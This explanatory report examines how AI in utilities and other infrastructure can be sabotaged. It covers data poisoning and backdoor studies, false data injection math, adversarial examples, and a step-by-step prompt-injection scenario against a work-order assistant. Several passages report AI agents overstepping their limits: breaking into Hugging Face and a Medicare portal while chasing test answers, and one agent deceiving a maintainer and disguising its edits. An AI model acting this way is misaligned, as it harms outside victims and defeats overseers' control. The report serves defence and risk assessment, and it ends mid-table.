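The chlorine adviser deserves attention first. Its recommendations take effect almost as directly as the pump scheduler's commands, a bad dose reaches the water supply quickly, and on most shifts nobody has practised working without it. The pump scheduler is the most dangerous of the three by formal authority alone, but its errors build up slowly, a low tank sets off an alarm, and the old rule can take over within an hour. The work-order assistant can wait, though it might matter most to a national regulator because its supplier has thousands of customers.

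Turning the answers into scores and adding them up would be a mistake, because a system with high authority and a good fallback could get the same total as one with low authority and no fallback, and the utility would need to treat them quite differently. One extra fact can also change the order. If Tarn Valley had a separate chlorine sensor on the outgoing pipe, with an alarm that does not depend on the adviser's data, operators could catch a bad dose within minutes and would seldom need to flush the pipes.

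The AI adviser added only part of this exposure. Chlorine was just as necessary before the AI, and a bad dose took just as long to flush out. But all eleven operators used to set the dose by hand, and nine are now out of practice. That loss of practice is part of the exposure the adviser added, and the utility can retrain the nine without waiting for a supplier.

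## How data, sensors and models can be tampered with

A saboteur could make Tarn Valley's chlorine adviser recommend a bad dose without breaking into it. The adviser learned from years of past readings, so false records could teach it the wrong dose. It also uses live readings, so a false one can make it recommend the wrong dose that same day. If it used a camera to judge how cloudy the water was, someone could mislead it by altering the camera's view. A saboteur who can replace the finished model, for example through a tampered update, doesn't need any of these methods.

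### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means planting false or crafted material in the data a model learns from. The simplest kind makes the model a little worse at everything. If a tenth of Tarn Valley's old records showed chlorine doses a fifth lower than the operators used, a model trained on the full set of records would tend to recommend doses about 2 percent too low. To change records in the plant's database, the saboteur usually has to be an insider or have already broken into the network. The operators would see a model slightly less accurate than they had hoped.

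Large language models learn mostly from the public web, so an attacker may only need to publish something that developers later collect. Some public datasets are lists of links, and anyone who buys an expired web address on such a list controls what later users download from it. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, reports that buying enough addresses to poison a dataset often costs about $1,000 and that for one dataset it cost as little as $60. The people who compile these lists can publish a digital fingerprint of each item, which lets users discard anything that has changed since. Fingerprints don't help with pages that a developer collects straight from the web, because there is no checked original to compare them with.

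A utility that buys a product built on a language model can't control any of this. The agencies suggest that buyers require suppliers to certify their models as free of known compromised data. This certification is useful, but it can't cover poisoned data that nobody has found.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A more selective kind of poisoning creates a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger might be a rare phrase in a language model, or an unusual combination of temperature and flow in a model that runs part of a plant.

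Developers normally validate a model by running it on examples kept out of its training and counting the errors. A backdoor causes no errors in this test if its trigger appears in none of the examples. Even if the trigger appears in one example in 10,000, the measured accuracy falls by at most 0.01 percentage points, which nobody would notice. The problem is worse if the test examples come from the same poisoned source as the training data, because the poisoned examples may list the saboteur's answer as correct.

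Thapa and colleagues warn that attackers could put backdoors into the models that detect intruders on a network. Such a model might catch every attack in the buyer's tests but miss an intruder who uses the backdoor's trigger. The operators would see nothing wrong before the intrusion and might not notice it afterwards. If they did notice the failure, they might be unable to reproduce it, because their usual tests do not contain the trigger.

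A backdoor is useless unless its trigger reaches the model at the right time, so a saboteur who poisons a model also needs either a way to influence its later inputs or a trigger that will occur on its own.

### The 250-document study

Until recently, researchers generally assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a language model's training data, such as 0.1 percent. That would make large models hard to poison, because even 0.1 percent of their training data is an enormous amount of text. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch with different numbers of poisoned documents (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

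The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers trained larger models on more text, as is normal practice, and the largest received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They aimed to implant a harmless behaviour, making the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise.

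The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised perplexity, a standard score of how unpredictable the models' writing was. A rise of 50 points meant the text was noticeably degraded, and successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200.

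Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. They trained one model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered most. Fine-tuning is closer than initial training to what a utility or its contractor might do. Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but Souly and colleagues say researchers have studied the practicality of this route less.

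These results suggest that organisations should not rely on clean data to remove a backdoor, despite official advice to dilute poisoned data. *AI Data Security* suggests adding clean data until it outnumbers a small amount of poison and the model "forgets" it. In the fine-tuning tests, a hundred times more clean data did not achieve this. Further clean training after the last poisoned example did slowly weaken a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The rate depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, but they had too few cases to explain why.

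The study's figure of 250 documents is weaker evidence about sabotage than it may seem. The researchers chose gibberish partly because it is easy to measure straight after pretraining, the first stage of training. They did not test whether a backdoor planted then would survive the further training that commercial developers use to make models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They also did not test whether 250 documents could teach a model something complicated, such as recommending a subtly unsafe valve setting. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would depend on a developer collecting them and not filtering them out. An operator who received gibberish would presumably stop using the model, but that could still seriously disrupt a service with no fallback.

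### Backdoors in AI agents

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up, tested two of the questions that the earlier study had left open. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining data, then trained the models on clean data to become agents that issue commands to a computer. The hidden behaviour was also more dangerous than gibberish, because the trigger was meant to make the agent issue a command that would download and run code from an attacker's server.

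The backdoor survived, and in the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 92.7 percent of test prompts when the trigger was ordinary text, such as a folder name containing a particular company's name. It succeeded on only 10.5 percent when the trigger was a rare string of symbols. The ordinary trigger is more worrying because the victim's own files may supply it, so the attacker doesn't need to get anything into the victim's system later.

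The 92.7 percent figure overstates how often the agent misbehaved. Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the command at least once. If the runs were independent, an agent that issued it in only 8 percent of runs would score about the same. The researchers chose this measure because a working agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a break-in, but the single-run rate matters more to a saboteur who needs the agent to fail on a particular night.

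Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean one. The poisoned models never issued the malicious command on a set of ordinary command-line tasks.

The attack also worked better on bigger models. With the ordinary trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1 percent at 600 million parameters to 51.9 percent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 percent at 4 billion. Hu and colleagues think larger models may better retain a rare association through later training. If the trend continues, the most capable models will be the most vulnerable, but results from three small models are weak evidence about models many times larger.

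The main tests also used much more poisoned data, about 100 million tokens (pieces of words) in a dataset of 100 billion, or 0.1 percent. The 250 documents in the earlier study came to about 420,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues tried rates as low as 0.0005 percent, about 500,000 tokens, and the largest model still sometimes issued the command, but they trained only one model for each of these lower-rate tests. Two of the researchers, Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, worked on both studies, so a separate team has yet to confirm the combined findings.

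Hu and colleagues assumed that all training after the first stage was clean, which may be too optimistic. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) considers an attacker who can plant material at more than one of the later stages, including the one where developers use comparisons of good and bad answers to teach a model how to behave.

The two main studies give an organisation assessing a language model it has bought reason to treat a backdoor as possible, even if the model has excellent test scores. They do not show that any product on sale contains one. By contrast, strangers on the web cannot add to the internal records that a utility's model uses to forecast demand, but that dataset is small, so an insider could alter a large share of it.

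### False data injection

False data injection alters sensor readings so that operators or a control system respond to conditions that do not exist. The best-known analysis concerns electricity grids, whose operators have long used a mathematical check to detect bad readings. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed how an attacker could get past this check.

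A control centre can't measure everything it needs to know about a grid, and its meters are never perfectly accurate. It therefore estimates the grid's state from many overlapping readings, a process called state estimation. In a common simplified model, the readings and the state are related by

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *z* is the list of meter readings, *x* is the list of unknown quantities that describe the grid's state, and *e* is the list of meter errors. *H* is a table of numbers that converts any state into the readings it should produce. The layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines determine these numbers. There are more readings than unknowns, so the readings can be partly checked against one another.

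The computer finds the estimate, *x̂*, that best fits the readings. It then calculates the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, which is the gap between the actual readings and those the estimate implies. If the overall size of the residual exceeds a threshold, the computer warns of bad data.

Now suppose an attacker adds a list of errors, *a*, to the readings. If *a* = *Hc* for some list *c*, the false readings are exactly what the meters would show if the true state had changed by *c*. The best-fitting estimate duly moves from *x̂* to *x̂* + *c*. The new residual is

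(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

The terms containing *c* cancel, so the residual is the same as before the attack. If the original readings passed the check, the falsified ones will too, however large *c* is.

In a small invented example, three equally accurate meters measure the same flow, and all should read 10. The flow is the only unknown, so the matrix *H* is a column of three ones and the best-fitting estimate is the average of the readings. The size of the disagreement is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps between each reading and that average.

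| Situation | Readings | Estimate | Gaps between readings and estimate | Size of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Attacker changes one meter | 16, 10, 10 | 12 | 4, −2, −2 | 4.9 |
| Attacker changes all three | 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Attacker cannot reach the third meter | 13, 13, 10 | 12 | 1, 1, −2 | 2.4 |

Suppose three meters measure the same quantity, each reads 10, and the estimate is their average. An attacker who changes one reading to 16 moves the estimate to 12, but that reading then visibly differs from the other two. Changing all three readings to 12 produces the same wrong estimate with no mismatch. If the third meter is protected, the attacker has to raise the other two readings to 13 to get an estimate of 12, and the mismatch returns.

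The protected meter reveals the change but not which readings are false, because the two altered meters agree with each other. A common way to clean up bad data, which Liu and colleagues describe, is to discard the reading with the largest residual and estimate again. Here, that would remove the protected meter's reading, leaving two readings of 13 and no disagreement. The operators have to know which meter is protected and give it more weight. Even then, the attacker can still shift the estimate slightly. If the check tolerates a disagreement of up to 1, the attacker can raise the two unprotected meters to 11.2 and move the estimate to 10.8 without an alarm.

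In the toy case the attacker needs every meter, but in a large grid a few can be enough. Each meter's reading depends on only a few nearby quantities, so an attacker can distort the estimate of one quantity by changing the readings around it. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on standard test grids, the largest of which had 1,122 meters. The attacker usually needed only 10 meters to introduce a chosen error into one chosen quantity in that grid, and four were enough at the weakest points of the test grids. An attacker who could only reach meters in random places would need 30 to 70 percent of a grid's meters for a reasonable chance of success.

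The attacker also needs to know *H*, which power companies generally keep secret, although outsiders can work out some of it. The attacker must also alter the readings, either at the meters or on their way to the control centre. Liu and colleagues accept that both are difficult. They worked with simulations and the simplified model, and left more realistic models of power flow to later research.

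During such an attack, the grid's operators would see readings that were consistent with one another but false. They might reroute power to relieve an overload that did not exist, or miss a real one. Contradictory evidence would have to come from another source, such as a crew on site or customers reporting a power cut.

### What learned models add to false data injection

Grids were already exposed to this attack in 2009, so most of the risk does not come from AI. But adopting AI can make the problem worse in at least three ways.

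Learned models often use inputs that are not related by any physical law. Engineers can check whether voltages and power flows are consistent, but they have no equation that exposes a false electricity price or a doctored weather forecast. They could train a second model to flag unusual inputs, but it can only compare them with its own training data, so it may accept a false price that falls within the normal range.

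AI projects also gather information that an attacker would otherwise struggle to get. CISA and its partners warn that collecting a plant's operating data in one place can help attackers plan more targeted damage. They add that readings used for training may persist in the model, in statistical form, for longer than the plant would have kept them. With enough past readings, an attacker might work out roughly how the meters move together, even if *H* remained secret.

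Retraining can also prolong the effects of temporary tampering. The same agencies advise operators to keep updating their models with new plant data, which helps to counter drift. But if someone falsifies a flow meter's readings for a month and the next version of the model is trained on them, they become poisoned training data. The model may then go on making bad recommendations after an engineer has replaced the meter.

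### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a model make an error. This can work even when the training data is clean and the sensor is working properly.

Suppose a railway uses a simple model to detect cracks in photographs of its rails. The model multiplies the brightness of each of 1,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, then adds up the results and reports a crack if the total exceeds 1. A photograph of one cracked rail scores 2. An attacker makes every pixel with a positive weight darker by 0.02 and every pixel with a negative weight brighter by 0.02. A person would hardly see the difference, but each change lowers the score by 0.002, so the 1,000 changes together lower it from 2 to 0 and the model doesn't report the crack.

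Random noise of the same size would typically change the score by only about 0.06, because most of the changes would cancel out. The attack works because all 1,000 changes move the score in the same direction. Real image models are far more complicated than this one, but small coordinated changes can cause errors in them for a similar reason.

The example also shows why an attack that works in a laboratory is often weaker in the field. Researchers in a laboratory may know every weight in the model, while a saboteur may have to guess which way to change each pixel. If the saboteur guesses correctly for only 60 percent of the pixels, the changes to the other 40 percent raise the score, so it falls by 0.4 instead of 2 and the model still detects the crack.

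Researchers can also change every pixel in a digital file, whereas a saboteur beside a railway can only paint part of the rail. A saboteur who controlled 50 pixels would have to change each one by 0.4 to have the same effect, which would leave an obvious mark. Rain, shadows, the camera's angle and differences in light from one train to the next would also alter the picture. Researchers have designed physical patterns that survive such changes, but these tend to be larger and easier to see.

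Thapa and colleagues complain that AI security research often assumes transparent models and controlled test environments, while infrastructure operators have to work with suppliers' closed systems, old equipment and incomplete data. They are mainly discussing defences, but attackers face many of the same conditions.

Closed systems give only partial protection. An attacker who can send a model many inputs and see its outputs may be able to build a working copy, which Thapa and colleagues call a surrogate, and use it to prepare the attack. A utility can make this harder by restricting who can query the model and how often.

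Physical adversarial examples therefore seem a poor choice for most saboteurs. Someone who can get close enough to paint a rail can probably damage it directly. The method is more practical where outsiders submit digital files, because the file reaches the model exactly as the attacker prepared it. For example, a saboteur might send a benefits office thousands of applications designed to make its fraud model raise false alarms, until staff could no longer process genuine claims. (Hostile instructions in text that an AI agent reads are a different problem, because the agent may carry them out.)

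Operators see different things depending on the saboteur's aim. In the railway example, the rail appears sound, so they have no reason to check it again. At the benefits office, they see a flood of alarms and may blame the model. If operators keep the original photographs and applications, investigators can at least examine them later.

### Sabotage disguised as drift

Most of these methods can also produce small errors that continue for months, which a saboteur could try to pass off as ordinary model drift.

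*AI Data Security* offers a rule of thumb that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt changes are more likely to be an attack. This is probably right about most attackers, who want quick results, but a patient saboteur can make the changes gradual. Drift can also be abrupt, as in the paper's own example of a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres.

Small errors take a long time to detect even when someone is looking for them. Suppose Tarn Valley's daily demand forecasts typically miss by 5 percent in either direction, and a saboteur makes them 1 percent too low on average. Over *n* days, chance alone moves the average error by about 5/√*n* percent. This falls to 0.5 percent after 100 days, when a 1 percent bias begins to stand out. Detection would take longer in practice because errors on neighbouring days tend to be similar.

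Frequent updates can hide the problem for even longer. If the utility retrains the model every month and compares each version only with the previous one, it may accept a loss of 0.2 percentage points each time as noise, even though these losses add up to 2.4 points over a year.

The need to stay hidden also limits the damage. A forecast that is 1 percent too low may only waste some electricity, and the model might run for years without anyone losing water. A saboteur could do more damage by concentrating the errors. Forecasts that are 10 percent too low on the ten hottest days of the year add less than 0.3 percentage points to the year's average error, but they could leave the tank short when people need the most water. This is close to a backdoor with hot weather as its trigger. An operator who checks accuracy separately for hot days, or for any other conditions in which failure would do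 serious harm, is much more likely to notice.

A saboteur can also disguise an attack as physical wear. If someone relabels the vibration records of failing bearings as healthy, a maintenance model trained on them will learn to ignore signs of wear. When a pump eventually breaks down, engineers will find a worn bearing, just as they would if someone had mislabeled the records by mistake. Outside analysts of Stuxnet had a related problem telling sabotage from ordinary failures, because many of Iran's centrifuges broke every year anyway. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone disguising sabotage as drift in an AI model, though a successful attempt would be unlikely to become public.

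If the organisation has kept an old version of the model, investigators can narrow down the cause of a model's poor performance by running both versions on current data. If the old version performs well and the new one does not, the retraining went wrong, and they should examine the new training data. If both perform badly, either the plant has changed or the readings are false, and a separate instrument can help show which.

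Finding out whether data, a sensor or a model was tampered with requires records that many organisations may not have. CISA and its partners recommend logging the inputs and outputs of AI systems with timestamps, and giving each AI system its own identity in the logs so that investigators can distinguish its actions from those of a person or another machine. When a supplier trains a model for a utility, the supplier may also hold the only copy of the training data. The two can then dispute whether the fault lies in the utility's sensors or the supplier's model.

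Finding false data does not establish whether anyone planted it. CERT Polska took months to explain why the Polish turbine had stopped, even with other attacks on the same day as a clue. An investigator looking into a slow decline would not have that clue, and might not know which month to examine. If a contractor enters a year of readings in the wrong units, the figures in the database will be the same whether the contractor made a mistake or acted on a foreign power's orders. Investigators would need other evidence, such as messages or payments, to tell which it was.

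## How AI agents with access rights can be turned to sabotage

An AI agent can act on its own errors because it has a working account and software tools, whereas a corrupted forecast does damage only when a person or a controller acts on it. For example, an agent doing a clerk's job in a utility's maintenance department reads emails from contractors, logs in to the repair system and changes records there. An outsider who can influence the agent, perhaps through one of those emails, can therefore use its access rights without stealing a password.

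Con artists have long tricked clerks into misusing their access. But a clerk who gets a strange request may phone a supervisor, and can do only limited damage in an afternoon. An agent can make hundreds of changes before anyone checks the first. Thapa and colleagues point out that the people who secured infrastructure in the past assumed decisions would be made at human speed. Thousands of organisations may also use the same agent, so a trick that works at one will probably work at others.

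### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing hostile instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that the system follows them. Suppose a saboteur wants to harm Tarn Valley Water through its work-order assistant, which needs a supervisor's approval to send out repair orders.

1. The saboteur sends in a report of a leaking hydrant. It includes a sentence telling any AI that reads it to mark the overdue repairs at the main pumping station as finished.
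2. The supervisor gives the assistant an ordinary task, which is to go through the morning's reports and draft the day's orders.
3. The assistant opens the reports, so the saboteur's sentence reaches the model together with the supervisor's request.
4. The model follows the sentence as though the supervisor had written it, and the assistant uses its own access rights to change the repair records.
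5. The assistant presents a normal-looking list of orders. The supervisor approves it, and no crew goes to the pumping station.

The supervisor's approval doesn't help, because it covers only the orders on the list and the damage comes from one that is missing.

A conventional program can keep instructions and data apart. If a customer types "delete all accounts" into the name field of a well-written web form, the program stores those words as the customer's name. A language model instead receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of any email it reads as one sequence of text. Developers can mark where the email begins and ends, and can train the model not to follow instructions between those marks. But training only makes the model more likely to ignore such instructions, and unusual wording can still get it to follow them.

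Developers also cannot train a model to ignore every instruction in outside material, because users often want it to follow some of them. A supervisor might ask the assistant to schedule repairs as the pump manufacturer's manual recommends. The model then has to identify which instructions the supervisor would want it to follow, and it will sometimes make mistakes. Superalign reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that the problem may never be fully solved within the model.

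### How often agents resist

In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with AI developers and government institutes to see how often people could hijack agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 leading models. To succeed, a participant usually had to make the agent do something harmful without showing any sign of it in its final reply. In one scenario, the participant had to make an agent checking a user's email mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

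Participants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times, and no model resisted them all. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably more resistant. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds up to August 2026.

These rates could overstate the danger, because participants could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a real saboteur would have to find out or guess. They could also understate it, because the total includes a lot of experimenting. Participants submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging, and 13 percent of those succeeded.

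A saboteur can also try more than once. The Decoder reported that in another Gray Swan test, which used especially strong attacks, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6 percent with ten attempts and 63 percent with 100. Some competing models failed as often as 92 percent of the time. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance, an attacker would almost always succeed within 100 attempts. The lower rate of 63 percent suggests that in some situations attacks on the model fail however often the attacker tries.

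Newer models resist these attacks better. For the system card (safety report) of Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, Anthropic tested models against 1,130 attacks from a later round of the competition. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5, 16.5 percent against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic was comparing its own product with its competitors', but it tested Claude without extra safeguards, while the other models may have had some.

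OpenAI's tests rank its models differently from Anthropic's. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives success rates for hidden instructions of 3.77 percent against Sol and 2.94 percent against Luna, another version of GPT-5.6. In Anthropic's comparison, Luna was much weaker than Sol, and attackers succeeded against it 43.9 percent of the time within 15 attempts. A buyer should therefore be wary of relying on one company's results to choose a model. OpenAI also found that attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against Sol only about 0.05 percent of the time, so a model that resists a hostile user may still be much less resistant to instructions hidden in a document.

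A low average success rate can also hide weak spots. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on coding tasks against an automated attacker that had improved its methods by practising on earlier models. The attacker succeeded in only 0.56 percent of its attempts, but with 200 attempts per scenario, it succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Adding a safeguard that checks incoming material for planted instructions reduced that number to four.

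The best results came from agents that use a web browser. With Anthropic's full safeguards, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is optimistic about this result, but notes that OpenAI admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. With only 129 scenarios tested, the true failure rate could still be about 2 percent of scenarios. The result also depends on safeguards in Anthropic's own products, and without them attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios. A contractor who builds an agent on the same model might leave out those safeguards.

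Attackers can make up for low success rates by reaching many agents at once. If 10,000 agents read a web page containing a planted instruction and 0.2 percent follow it, the attacker has hijacked 20. Attacking a particular utility is harder, because repeated attempts give its staff more chances to notice.

### A destructive instruction in Amazon's coding assistant

An attacker can also plant an instruction in the agent's own software. This happened in July 2025 to Amazon Q Developer, an assistant that helps programmers write and run code. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (Amazon Web Services, 2025) reports that an access token in the system that builds the software had broader rights than it needed. The attacker used the token to add malicious code to the assistant's public code repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code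 in version 1.84.0. The code was supposed to start the assistant on programmers' computers and give it a destructive instruction.

Everyone who installed version 1.84.0 received the code. AWS withdrew the version and told customers to remove it, but its bulletin does not give the number of installations.

AWS says the code did no harm because a mistake in its syntax stopped it from running. The public vulnerability record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), also describes the code as inert, though it probably relies on AWS's analysis. The explanation is plausible, and outsiders with a copy of that version could check it. AWS did not say whether the error was accidental. According to BeyondMachines, the attacker told the news site 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's "AI security theater", so embarrassing the company may have mattered more than destroying anything. Whether or not the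 attacker made the error on purpose, it protected customers after Amazon's own checks had missed the code.

The SolarWinds hackers had also used a supplier's update to reach its customers, but the Amazon Q attacker could leave much of the work to the assistant. A conventional wiper needs code to find and delete the right files, whereas an agent can work out the steps from a request in plain English. Security software that looks for known malicious programs may also not flag such a request as dangerous.

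The same assistant was also vulnerable to ordinary prompt injection. In October 2025, AWS acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that a malicious file could make the assistant run some commands without asking the user for confirmation. The user first had to open a chat and have the assistant read the file.

### Agents that acted without authorisation

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, or tried to, without anyone telling them to.

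The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of OpenAI's agents broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were looking for answers to the test. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also got into OpenAI's own research systems and an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another AI company.

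Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI received a security alert on 19 July, connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July, eight days after the main intrusion.

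OpenAI could have acted earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the managers who handled a related security incident in July did not realise how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI also had a system that monitors the reasoning agents write down as they work, but was not using it on these tests. The company estimates that the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because it is for the version in use in August, after OpenAI had studied what went wrong.

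Outsiders have only a partial account of what OpenAI's agents did. Researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI set the terms and limited them to roughly one week, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also did not disclose that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German coding wiki. After other researchers published their findings, the company said it had not done so because the episode was similar to ones it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

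A breach in Australia took much longer to come to light, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the delays from emails and text messages released in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or deleted any data. Researchers use the portal for aggregate figures, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

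OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old test records after the Hugging Face incident, and had documented it by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff saw it about a day and a half later. The public learned of the breach on 24 September, and the government's investigation will also consider why government systems missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

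At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI had by then told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted more facts, and that it now notifies victims before it fully understands what happened. OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

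The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a problem in its own tests on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system. Staff stopped the tests within an hour, and the institute disclosed the incident a week later. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Agents also attempted prompt injection by planting instructions for other AI systems to find and follow. AISI found no resulting harm.

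The 10 runs out of 122 were spread very unevenly across models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of them, although AISI used it in only 43 runs, a rate of about one in five. These nine runs were not independent, however, because one agent's sustained effort produced most of the actions, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

The conditions AISI created were also unusual. It gave the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt wrongly suggested that the agent could not solve the exercise within the intended limits. AISI is still unsure when the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people, or whether they thought these people were part of the exercise.

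### Do these cases count as sabotage?

Sabotage is deliberate, but neither OpenAI nor AISI wanted these attacks, and no outside enemy directed the agents. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, and one of his employees concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended. Australia's cyber intelligence agency, ASD (2026), uses the term "specification gaming" for shortcuts that technically achieve an objective but conflict with what the user meant.

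AISI's most serious case is harder to excuse as a shortcut, because the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone publicly challenged the malicious code. The agent was still trying to complete the exercise, but damage can be deliberate even when it is a means to another goal. A burglar who cuts a power line to disable an alarm, for example, damages the line on purpose. Whether the case counts as attempted sabotage depends partly on whether an AI can intend anything in this sense, which is disputed.

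An organisation can lose a service whether the cause is sabotage or an accident. On 4 July, OpenAI's agents put so much load on one of the company's internal servers that it stopped working. Nobody seems to have intended this, but a utility that depended on the server would have had the same outage as from sabotage.

A saboteur who hijacked an agent with this much access could do far more. At Hugging Face, the agents gained administrator-level control of several groups of servers. A saboteur with that control could probably have deleted models and datasets, or replaced them with corrupted copies for other organisations to download. The Medicare agent's test file suggests that a hijacked agent might also have been able to tamper with the portal.

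It is less certain that an attacker could steer an agent that far. Gray Swan's competition tested single harmful actions, whereas the Hugging Face breach took days of work. OpenAI's agents were also running without the usual protections. The company later repeated the hacking test with the setup it uses for ChatGPT and found that this could reduce the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

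Still, the breach offers some evidence that outside text can lead an agent to exceed its limits. One agent had paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems seemed unauthorised. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. A saboteur who could post messages to the agents might have been able to do the same. Some agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

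### AI as the saboteur

A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could commit sabotage itself. It might damage a service to gain resources or to prevent its developers from replacing it, and then hide what it had done. Anthropic took the possibility seriously enough to publish a Sabotage Risk Report in February 2026. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI called the Mythos 5 case its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically told to. Anthropic's internal monitoring of Opus 5 also caught attempts to get round network restrictions, and an early version guessed passwords after it was accidentally logged out of a service. But the agents at OpenAI and AISI seem to have been pursuing tasks that people had set, and there is no good evidence that they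 had a separate goal that sabotage would serve. AISI also saw only a few events under artificial conditions, and found no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. A model that concealed its aims well might leave no such sign, so the theory is hard to disprove, but the absence of signs is not evidence for it.

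## How one shared supplier can expose many organisations

Most of the attacks described so far would hit one organisation at a time. But few organisations build their own AI, and those that buy from the same supplier can all fail at once if an attack hits a component they share. This is called common-mode failure.

### The AI supply chain, link by link

Thapa and colleagues point out that the AI supply chain includes cloud services and hardware as well as code, data and trained models. Six links in this chain matter most here, and a compromise spreads differently through each.

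| Link | What customers share | Whom one compromise reaches, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
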